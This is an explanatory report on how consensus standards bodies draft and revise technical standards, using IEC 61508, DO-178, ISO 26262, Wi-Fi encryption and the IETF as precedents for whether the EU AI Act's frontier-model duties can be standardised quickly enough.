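# Whether consensus standards bodies can keep pace with frontier AI risks

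## What consensus standards are and what keeping pace would require

A technical standard is a document that sets out how people should make, measure, test or manage something, such as the strength of a helmet or the format of a message between two computers. Most standards are voluntary, and companies follow them because customers ask for it, because their products have to work with other companies' products, or because a law makes the standard the easiest way to show that a product is legal. A consensus standard is one that a committee of interested parties has agreed on after resolving or answering its members' serious objections.

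The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish many international standards. ISO covers most subjects, and IEC covers electrical and electronic ones. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom. Europe has its own bodies: CEN, its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI, which works on telecommunications.

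Legislators have relied on consensus standards bodies for decades. A parliament can require that a lift or a toy be safe, but it has neither the staff nor the time to specify the tests, so it leaves those to engineers. This works if the technology changes slowly enough for a committee to describe it. Frontier AI models (those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time) make that condition hard to meet, because developers replace them within months and committees take years.

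### Consensus and the path of a draft

Standards bodies use "consensus" in a weaker sense than the everyday one, in which everyone agrees. ISO/IEC (2026) define it in their joint rulebook, the Directives, as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take every party's views into account. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance page for its national members, gives the same definition alongside one of unanimity, which means that nobody votes against.

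An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone raises it at a minuted meeting, maintains it, and has the support of an important part of the affected interests. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection meets this test and, if it does, must try in good faith to resolve it. If that fails, the leadership can record the objection and proceed, and the objector can appeal. No single company or country therefore holds a veto. Fixed periods for comment and voting, and the duty to respond to every comment, contribute more to delays than sustained opposition does.

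A draft goes through these stages under the ISO/IEC rules:

| Stage | What happens | Formal period |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's participating countries vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a working draft | No set length |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a committee draft, and on further drafts until the chair finds consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
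| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment on an enquiry draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies take a final vote, with no more technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

To start a project, two thirds of the participating countries that vote must be in favour, and four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) must also name experts to do the work. At the enquiry stage, ISO's national members show the draft to as many interested people in their countries as they can and base their vote on the comments. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating countries approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative, and the same thresholds apply to the final vote. A committee can skip the committee stage if its experts already agree, and an enquiry draft that passes without needing technical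 changes goes straight to publication.

The periods in the table add up to 44 weeks for a draft that circulates once at each stage, not counting the time to write it. Secretariats also get time for office work between these periods: 4 weeks to compile comments, up to 16 to submit the enquiry draft, up to 16 to prepare the final text and up to 12 to send it out for the last vote. A project that uses all of this time spends 92 weeks on voting and paperwork.

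ISO has changed its official targets several times. In 2003 it set up three tracks of two, three and four years, with three as the default. By 2020, its guide for committee delegates listed tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months to publication, with the enquiry draft due at 8, 12 and 24 months (ISO, 2020). In a letter of 1 May 2026, ISO (2026) announced the end of separate tracks. Since 5 October 2026, every project has had 36 months to reach the approval stage. An international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, and the central office cancels projects that run over.

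That limit is stricter than it was, but it applies only from when the project enters the committee's work programme. Before then, a committee may study the subject as a "preliminary work item" for up to 24 months. With the proposal vote and the extension, a standard can take more than six years from first study to publication under the rules.

The European process is similar. According to Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted*, national bodies stop their own work on the subject, experts write a draft, the public comments, and the national members take a weighted vote. An approved European Standard has more national force than an international one, because CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) requires every member to adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The same rules provide for a lesser document, the Technical Specification,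 for subjects on which the members cannot yet agree or which are "still under technical development". Frontier AI safety seems to fit that description. But a harmonised standard, the kind that EU law gives special effect, has to be a European Standard, so a committee that chooses a Technical Specification gives up that legal effect.

### Who sits on the committees, and who pays

Individual experts write the standards that countries vote on. National bodies appoint these experts to working groups, but under the ISO/IEC rules the experts act in a personal capacity. The rules count the experts' time and travel as part of the cost of the system, along with spending by the national bodies and by the Geneva offices, which are funded mainly by members' dues. An expert's employer or client usually pays for the time, which favours organisations that can spare a specialist for several years.

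*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how companies take part in JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. A company joins a national body, pays the membership fee and asks for a place in its delegation. A multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made much the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants also take part, and they do not have to declare publicly who is paying them.

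Sources disagree about how far companies dominate JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who said online that they took part. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24), while 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The European Commission, replying to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Neither figure is a full count. Corporate Europe Observatory could count only people who advertise their role, which consultants have a business reason to do. The questionnaire relied on self-reporting, and its "independents" could include people whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have called consultants. The Commission cannot settle this from the membership list, because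 the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

Who brings a written proposal may matter more than how many people each group sends. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. This seems especially likely for frontier models, since only a few developers have first-hand experience of testing them.

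Public money offsets some of the imbalance. Each year the European Commission gives on average €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, while Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million. Those sums cover the groups' standards work in every field, from toys to machinery. Individual experts can apply to StandICT, an EU-backed fellowship programme that has paid out over €7 million to more than 900 people, according to the European Commission. That averages roughly €8,000 each, too little to replace a salary for long.

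### How EU law gives a voluntary text its force

Since 1985 the EU has written many of its product laws in two layers. The law itself contains only "essential requirements", for instance that a product must not endanger its user. The technical detail goes into harmonised standards, by the following steps:

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, a formal decision asking one or more of the European bodies to write standards for a given law by a given date.
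2. The bodies draft and adopt the standards. Commission officials attend meetings as observers and advise on the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
3. The Commission assesses whether the finished standards meet the request and the law.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. This is citation.
5. From then on, anyone who follows a cited standard enjoys a presumption of conformity: the law assumes that they meet the requirements which the standard covers.

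A company may still ignore the standard and prove by other means that it complies. If it follows the standard, the presumption spares it that work and, according to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards, shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity. This is a large benefit to base on a privately written document, so the quality of the Commission's review matters. For AI standards, reviewers will use a checklist to confirm, among other things, that tests are reproducible and that requirements concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Where suitable standards are missing, the AI Act also allows the Commission to adopt its own technical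 text, called a common specification.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice settled the legal status of cited standards. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from a building in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because the stone fill underneath contained pyrite. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such fill, which the Court could do only if the standard was EU law. The Court held that it was, because a private body had written the text at the European Commission's request and under its supervision, and citation had given the standard legal effects. The Commission accepts that the ruling obliges it to monitor the drafting in detail and to check the final text before citing it.

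If a standard is part of the law, people should presumably be able to read it without buying it. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in consumer products. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the Court ruled for the groups because there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such texts. The Commission reads the judgment as applying only once a standard has been cited, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions stay closed. Outsiders can comment on a draft at the public enquiry, but they cannot see the discussions that produced it.

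### What the AI Act means by a model and a systemic risk

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Much of it covers high-risk AI systems, which are systems for listed uses or products such as recruitment or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Act defines these as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

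The Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable of these models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, and outsiders would find it hard to apply. The Act therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to train it, a figure that anyone with the training records can calculate. The Commission can designate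 models below that threshold, and can change the threshold itself without new legislation.

Providers of these models have to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what result should count as a failure. A standard could specify both. Article 40 of the EU AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, to the extent that a cited standard covers the duty in question. The Act therefore provides for a frontier-model standard, but there isn't one yet. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested such standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that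 its research service keeps up to date. The Commission points model providers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption. It requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, but JTC 21 missed the deadlines.

### How fast the subject moves

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems no longer distinguished the best models.

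AI agents have made a similar jump on paid work, from a similar starting point. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

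The pace of AI progress may be rising. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one developer and one kind of task.

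Suppose a committee had started a standard for frontier models in July 2025, on the 36-month track described in ISO's guide. The enquiry draft would be due in July 2027 and publication in July 2028. If the experts had chosen FrontierMath Tier 4 to measure dangerous mathematical ability, the test would have stopped being informative ten months before the public saw a draft. If the faster rate of improvement that METR estimated held for all three years, models would improve as much during the project as they did in six years at the earlier rate.

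This doesn't quite show that three years is too long, because benchmark scores measure ability, and a model's dangers also depend on who can use it and what safeguards surround it. Requirements also become outdated at different rates. A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days will probably make sense for any model that developers build this decade. A list of test questions, or of known ways to trick a model, may be out of date by the time the committee has finished answering comments on it. Keeping pace therefore means bringing the parts of a standard that date quickly into force, and replacing them, before they stop measuring anything.

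### Four yardsticks

Standards differ too much in subject for a single measure of success, but four questions apply to all of them.

One measure of pace is how long a standard's first edition took, from the formal start of work, such as a standardisation request or an approved proposal, to publication. For a harmonised standard, the date of citation also matters, because the standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is cited.

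For a fast-moving technology, the time a committee takes to revise a standard may matter more than the time it takes to produce the first version. A committee that needs five years for its first text but can amend it in four months might serve regulators better than one that finishes in two years and then leaves the text unchanged for ten. ISO's general rules do not make amendment especially quick, because the 36-month limit in its new regime also applies to amendments. From May 2027, each committee will also have to maintain its own documents around "stability dates", which will replace the current periodic reviews.

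An account of who drafted a standard includes who paid the experts, who supplied the first text, and which countries or companies had a vote.

Standards differ in whether they can catch a failing product. One standard might require a developer to have a procedure for testing whether its model helps people make weapons, while another might name the tests and set a pass mark. An inspector using the first can catch a developer that has no procedure, but only the second lets the inspector fail a dangerous model whose developer has excellent paperwork. Standards bodies tend to favour procedures. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that their focus on process tends to make it harder to enforce an outcome, and Shrishak warned that a company can meet every requirement while the harm remains. The Commission's checklist instead favours reproducible tests of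 the product. For frontier models, such requirements also go out of date fastest, because a pass mark stops being useful when the test behind it does.

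## Functional safety: IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and DO-178

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a switch that stops a pump before a tank overflows. In December 2005 such a switch failed at a fuel depot in Buncefield, England. Fuel spilled out, turned to vapour and exploded, and firefighters needed four days to put out the blaze (Erdmann, 2008, *How functional safety helps to save lives*).

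Engineers have put software into safety-critical systems since the 1970s, and standards committees have had to decide how much evidence regulators should require before trusting it. Their work is probably the closest precedent for a frontier-model standard, because it deals with software whose failures can kill people and are hard to predict. IEC 61508 covers industrial equipment in general, DO-178 covers aircraft and ISO 26262 covers cars.

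### Forty years of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 began with Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces workplace safety law. HSE issued a booklet on programmable electronics in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987, as Brazendale (1995) recounted while the international standard was still a draft. IEC set up a task group in 1985 to consider such a standard, then assigned the drafting to subcommittee 65A, which works on industrial measurement and control. Ron Bell of HSE chaired IEC's working group on functional safety. The other experts came mainly from makers of control equipment, companies that ran hazardous plants, and testing bodies.

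IEC published Part 1 of IEC 61508 in December 1998, thirteen years after the task group started (IEC 1998), and the last of the seven parts came out in 2000. By then HSE was already using conformity with the standard as a guide when it took enforcement action after accidents. The second edition replaced Part 1 in April 2010 (IEC 2010).

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Peter Ladkin, who chairs the German committee that follows the work, announced the release of a full committee draft in October 2022 (Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). The enquiry vote on Part 3, which covers software, closed on 16 May 2025, according to iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN IEC 61508-3:2025* (2025). Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, lists 13 November 2026 as the close of the final vote. The 61508 Association, a British group whose members help with the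 revision, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), which would be almost 17 years after the second edition. The enquiry vote took only 12 weeks, but another 18 months passed before the final vote closed.

Some of the delay came from disputes that no voting rule could have shortened. Ladkin wrote that experts disagreed widely about how to judge software from its operating history. He expected even more unhappiness about cybersecurity, which the draft essentially left out. He had reduced his part in the revision over that issue in December 2019, and he blamed large companies' manoeuvring over liability. According to Genorma, the finished text still has no requirements for dealing with attackers beyond the initial hazard analysis and refers engineers to separate security standards.

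### How a hazard becomes a set of requirements

A team using IEC 61508 first lists the dangerous events that the equipment could cause, estimates how often each would happen without protection, and decides what frequency would be tolerable. The safety functions must then reduce the frequency of each event to the tolerable level.

A fuel tank might overflow once every ten years if only the operator's attention prevented it. If the company can tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years, an automatic shut-off has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail on at most one demand in 500. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this shut-off needs SIL 2. Equipment that works continuously, such as a speed controller, has a target for failures per hour instead.

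Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, set out the bands, together with the failure-free operation that an advisory annex to the standard lists as sufficient evidence for each:

| Level | Failures per demand, for rarely used functions | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
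| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 billion |

Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design meets its failure-rate band. Valves and relays wear out at rates that manufacturers have measured, so the team can add up the rates and fit a second valve if the total is too high. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails whenever an input reaches a mistake that has been in the program from the first day.

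IEC 61508 handles software mainly through tables of methods, graded by safety integrity level (SIL). A method may be recommended, highly recommended or positively not recommended, and a team must justify any departure from the strong recommendations. Probabilistic testing, running the program on a large random sample of realistic inputs, becomes highly recommended for the final validation of software at SIL 4. The 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

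### Why testing cannot do the job alone

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100 million hours, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. With λ at 10^-8, T is about 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years.

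This is the annex's figure for SIL 3, and it is conservative because it corresponds to the strict end of the band. Showing that a system falls anywhere in the band would take a tenth as long, which is still 3,400 years.

Running a thousand copies at once would shorten the wait to 34 years. But Daniels and Tudor argue that a million copies running for an hour are poor evidence about one copy running for a million hours. A program with a 16-bit counter can work perfectly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. One that mishandles 29 February can run for almost four years before anyone notices. The calculation also holds only for one version of the software, on the same hardware, in the same pattern of use. If the developer changes the program, the count of operating hours generally goes back to zero.

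The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had made the general case in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a common target for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

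Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as developers fix it, using data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

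Redundancy also helps software less than hardware. If separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote, the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, this happens about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. People seem to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Showing that joint failures are rare enough requires testing for them directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

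Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower the reliability target to something testable or give up measuring reliability by experiment. The safety standards take the second option for software. They prescribe how people specify, write, review and test the program, and they use architecture, such as an independent shut-off with a much simpler job, to contain the remaining mistakes.

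### DO-178 and the argument about process

According to Aviation Today (2005), aviation regulators realised in the late 1970s that they needed industry-accepted guidance on airborne software. RTCA, a US non-profit that writes aviation guidance, set up Special Committee 145 to produce it. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the later history. The first DO-178 appeared in 1982 and a revision in 1985. Work on DO-178B, a complete rewrite, began in autumn 1989 and ended in December 1992. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, approved a joint committee for DO-178C in December 2004, and the committee finished in November 2011. Regulators recognised the result in 2013.

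The DO-178B rewrite took about three years. The later update, DO-178C, took seven, even though it was not meant to make compliance harder. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) describes its aim as modernising the text "without raising the bar". The committee had to stay compatible with the old version, consider the economic cost of changes and coordinate with certification authorities. It repeatedly discussed how far it could change the existing wording. Its parent bodies rejected a merger with the sister document for ground systems, partly because some companies feared side effects on projects already under way. A widely used standard seems to become harder to revise as more companies build their products around it.

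The committee kept the core objectives of DO-178C independent of any particular programming technique and wrote separate supplements that adapt them to model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). RTCA can therefore add a supplement without reopening the core.

DO-178C classifies software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, from Level A, for catastrophic failures, to Level E, which has no objectives. Testing requirements become stricter toward Level A. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program, and at Level B they must also cover both outcomes of every decision. Level A also requires showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. An inspector can check from the records whether these requirements were met.

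DO-178 is formally voluntary. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, though a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The effect resembles the EU's presumption of conformity.

A Level A label doesn't specify a failure rate, and DO-178C explicitly warns against using its levels to infer one. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini objected in 1993 that certification on this basis "falls far short of providing the assurance needed", as Daniels and Tudor report. Good practice might produce an extremely reliable program, but nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time. Two teams could meet every objective and produce software whose failure rates differed a thousandfold. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing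 Software Reliability* that only fairly modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

Daniels and Tudor reply that the long service record now exists. When they wrote, about 27,000 commercial jets were flying, and aircraft makers had used DO-178B or its successor for nearly 30 years. In that time, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software developed to these standards failing to implement its requirements correctly.

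The service record is good evidence that software developed under DO-178 meets its requirements, but not that those requirements are safe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous because they let the software push the nose down after one sensor failed. Holloway and Graydon had already reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that it depends heavily on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements. The service record also reflects pilots, backup systems and maintenance as well as software, and it came decades too late to help the regulators who had to decide in 1992 whether to accept the standard.

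### ISO 26262

Carmakers adapted IEC 61508 because it suited one-off industrial plants better than mass-produced cars driven by ordinary people. German and French companies worked on their own rules in the early 2000s, and an ISO working group took up the subject in 2005. The first edition of ISO 26262 came out about six years later, in 2011. The second edition, in December 2018, extended the standard from passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles and added guidance on semiconductors.

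Carmakers, parts suppliers and chip companies wrote most of ISO 26262, and no regulator had the role that the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had in IEC 61508. ISO 26262 spread largely because carmakers required it in their contracts with suppliers.

Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether a driver could keep control. Steering that locks at motorway speed rates badly on all three and gets the top level, ASIL D. For random hardware failures, the target at that level is usually fewer than one per 100 million hours, the same rate as in the calculation above. For software, ISO 26262 prescribes methods but sets no target failure rate.

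### What the committees did about machine learning

Trained neural networks undermine this approach because the prescribed methods assume that people wrote the program. An auditor of ordinary software can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and check whether tests reached every branch. A network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The code that multiplies them is short and has few branches, so one test image can exercise nearly all of it while revealing almost nothing about how the network treats other images.

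Cars with neural-network vision were on sale by the mid-2010s. The standards followed over the next decade:

| Document | Subject | Time taken | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Driving functions that are unsafe without any fault | Preliminary specification in January 2019, full standard in June 2022 | International standard |
| UL 4600 | Safety arguments for driverless vehicles | Voting panel convened in 2019, published in April 2020 | US consensus standard, with new editions in 2022 and 2023 |
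| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI in general | About four years, published in January 2024 | Technical report, without requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | About three years, published in December 2024 | Provisional specification, which ISO must convert or withdraw within six years |

ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, for example because the camera system misses a pedestrian against low sun. Engineers classify driving situations as safe or hazardous and as known or unknown, then use analysis, simulation and road tests to find the unknown hazards and reduce the known ones. They have to decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable, because the standard doesn't set a numerical limit.

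UL 4600 was the quickest, probably because Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had led the writing of a full draft before the panel began to vote. It requires a company to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard lists what the argument has to cover but lets the company choose its methods. This makes it easier to keep current than a table of methods, but it makes the assessor's job harder, because the assessor has to judge the quality of the argument.

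The two bodies' AI committee and IEC's subcommittee 65A jointly wrote the ISO/IEC report, which sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A large language model in charge of a safety function would probably belong in Class III, so by the report's classification there is not yet a sufficient set of methods to standardise. The committees have since started turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

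ISO/PAS 8800 goes further for cars by requiring developers to specify what their training and test data must contain, analyse the network's errors, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the system on the road. But it too lacks a general threshold for accepting a trained network. IEC 61508, the parent standard, seems to have changed little in how it treats machine learning. Genorma's list of the main changes in the third edition's software part includes regression testing, formal methods and software tools, but not machine learning.

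### Which conditions frontier models lack

The older standards had an authority or a powerful customer behind them. HSE helped to write IEC 61508 and then used it in enforcement, the FAA accepted DO-178, and carmakers could refuse a supplier who ignored ISO 26262. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could rely on a standard for frontier models in much the same way if a suitable one existed.

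The standards' reliance on known hazards is a bigger problem. IEC 61508 begins with a list of dangerous events and an estimate of how often each would occur, and even the standards for machine learning in cars assume a defined task in a defined environment. A plant operator knows that tanks can overflow. The developer of a general-purpose model can name some hazards, such as help with a cyberattack, but can't list everything users will ask of the model or estimate how often a given hazard will arise. Even in aviation, which has decades of experience with its hazards, engineers missed one that led to the 737 MAX crashes, and following the software standard did not reveal it.

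Some of a frontier model's users will also try to make it fail. The failure-free-hours calculation works only if the inputs during the test resemble the inputs in use, and an attacker looks for inputs that the test left out. IEC 61508 could leave attackers to other standards because, for most of the standard's history, the main threats to a valve controller were heat and wear, whereas misuse is one of the main risks for a frontier model.

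Aircraft and industrial plants also keep the same software for years, and engineers recheck it when they change it, so slow, expensive evidence is worthwhile. This stability explains how aviation could keep using DO-178B for 19 years. Programming had changed by 2011, but Pothon records that the standard's basic principles still held. Frontier developers replace their models within months. Evidence about one model covers, at best, the situations that testers thought to try, and it may not apply to the model's successor.

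RTCA's committee wrote the first DO-178 when airborne software was about a decade old, so a committee can write a standard without a long accident record, but it needs one to find out whether the standard works. Aviation found out over three decades of flights, with investigators examining each crash, while the software and the rules for writing it stayed much the same. Developers of frontier models could build up a comparable record of minor, frequent failures, especially if they report incidents in a consistent form. They can't do this for rare catastrophes, because they will have replaced each model many times before enough experience accumulates.

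## Internet and cryptography standards: Wi-Fi, TLS and post-quantum encryption

Committees that write security standards learn about their mistakes much sooner than committees that write safety standards. It took decades of flights to show whether DO-178, aviation's software standard, worked. Researchers deliberately attack encryption, and others can usually repeat a successful attack within days. Committees have then taken from less than two years to most of a decade to replace the faulty text.

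### Wi-Fi encryption

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body, publishes the 802.11 standards that Wi-Fi devices follow. The original 1997 standard included Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), an encryption method meant to make a radio link as private as a cable. WEP uses the RC4 cipher, which turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bits and combines the stream with the message. If two messages are encrypted with the same stream, an eavesdropper can learn something about their contents by comparing them, so WEP attaches a 24-bit number to the key to vary the stream from packet to packet.

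The number that WEP joined to the encryption key was too short. It had fewer than 17 million possible values, which a busy network could use up in a few hours, according to a 2007 guide from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2001 the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found a worse flaw in how WEP joined the two, which let an eavesdropper work out the key from several million packets. Another team built the attack within a week. Stubblefield and Rubin (2001), in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP*, reported recovering the 128-bit key of a working network, with its administrators' permission, just by listening to its traffic.

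IEEE was already preparing a replacement for WEP, because cryptographers had been publishing other flaws in it since autumn 2000. It authorised work on the new standard, 802.11i, on 30 May 2001 and approved it on 24 June 2004, about 37 months later (IEEE, 2004).

The Wi-Fi Alliance, a consortium of equipment makers that certifies products, decided not to wait for IEEE to finish 802.11i. Its chair, Dennis Eaton, expected IEEE to need about another year and called that "a little too long", according to InternetNews' *WPA*. On 31 October 2002 the Alliance announced a stopgap, Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), assembled from parts of the 802.11i draft. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2003) reported on 29 April that the first products had passed its tests, 20 months after the attack on WEP and 14 months before IEEE finished.

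WPA had to run on equipment people already owned, much of which could not handle the stronger Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), so the designers kept RC4 and built a scheme called TKIP around it. TKIP mixes a new key for each packet, which defeats the 2001 attack, and numbers the packets so that an attacker cannot replay old ones. It also attaches a code named Michael, which lets the receiver detect altered messages.

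Michael, TKIP's check against forged messages, was its weakest part. To suit slow processors, its designers settled for about 20 bits of security, so an attacker sending random forgeries would succeed within about a million attempts. To compensate, they made networks shut out TKIP users for a minute after detecting two forgeries in quick succession. This slowed guessing but gave attackers an easy way to knock a network offline. WPA also left out AES, which 802.11i made available in 2004 to anyone with new enough hardware.

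TKIP was a stopgap, but it stayed in use much longer than intended. Researchers published a practical attack on it in 2009. Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef (2019), in *Practical Side-Channel Attacks against WPA-TKIP*, surveyed 23,926 protected networks in the United States, Belgium and Germany in December 2018 and found that 45% still supported TKIP. Their attacks recovered the Michael key in one to four minutes, after which an attacker could decrypt and inject traffic.

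IEEE also struggled to delete WEP from its standard. *Resolution for WEP/TKIP removal CIDs* (Smith, 2018) describes straw polls in 2017 in which nobody wanted to leave the text unchanged and members favoured removing WEP by 16 to 8, short of the 75% that the 802.11 group requires for technical decisions. Some members pointed out that many devices still used WEP, and others worried that makers of those devices would suddenly be selling non-compliant products. One comment was "Enough is enough after 16 years," but the group did not reach consensus. In November 2022, a working paper from IEEE (2022) was still proposing to remove WEP, and only to mark TKIP as obsolete.

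By then the Wi-Fi Alliance had again acted on its own, refusing to certify newer access points that accepted WEP connections. Manufacturers who wanted its logo had to drop WEP support, regardless of what the IEEE standard allowed.

### Commercial interests and delay

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the rules for how computers exchange data over the internet. It is more open than ISO, since anyone can join a working group's mailing list and post a draft, and countries have no votes. A working group's chair decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning that one view clearly dominates. A steering group then reviews the draft and asks the whole IETF for comments before publication.

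The IETF became slower despite this openness. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe examined 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days from first version to last revision. That average rose from 490 days for drafts submitted in 1993 to 1,002 days for those submitted in 2001.

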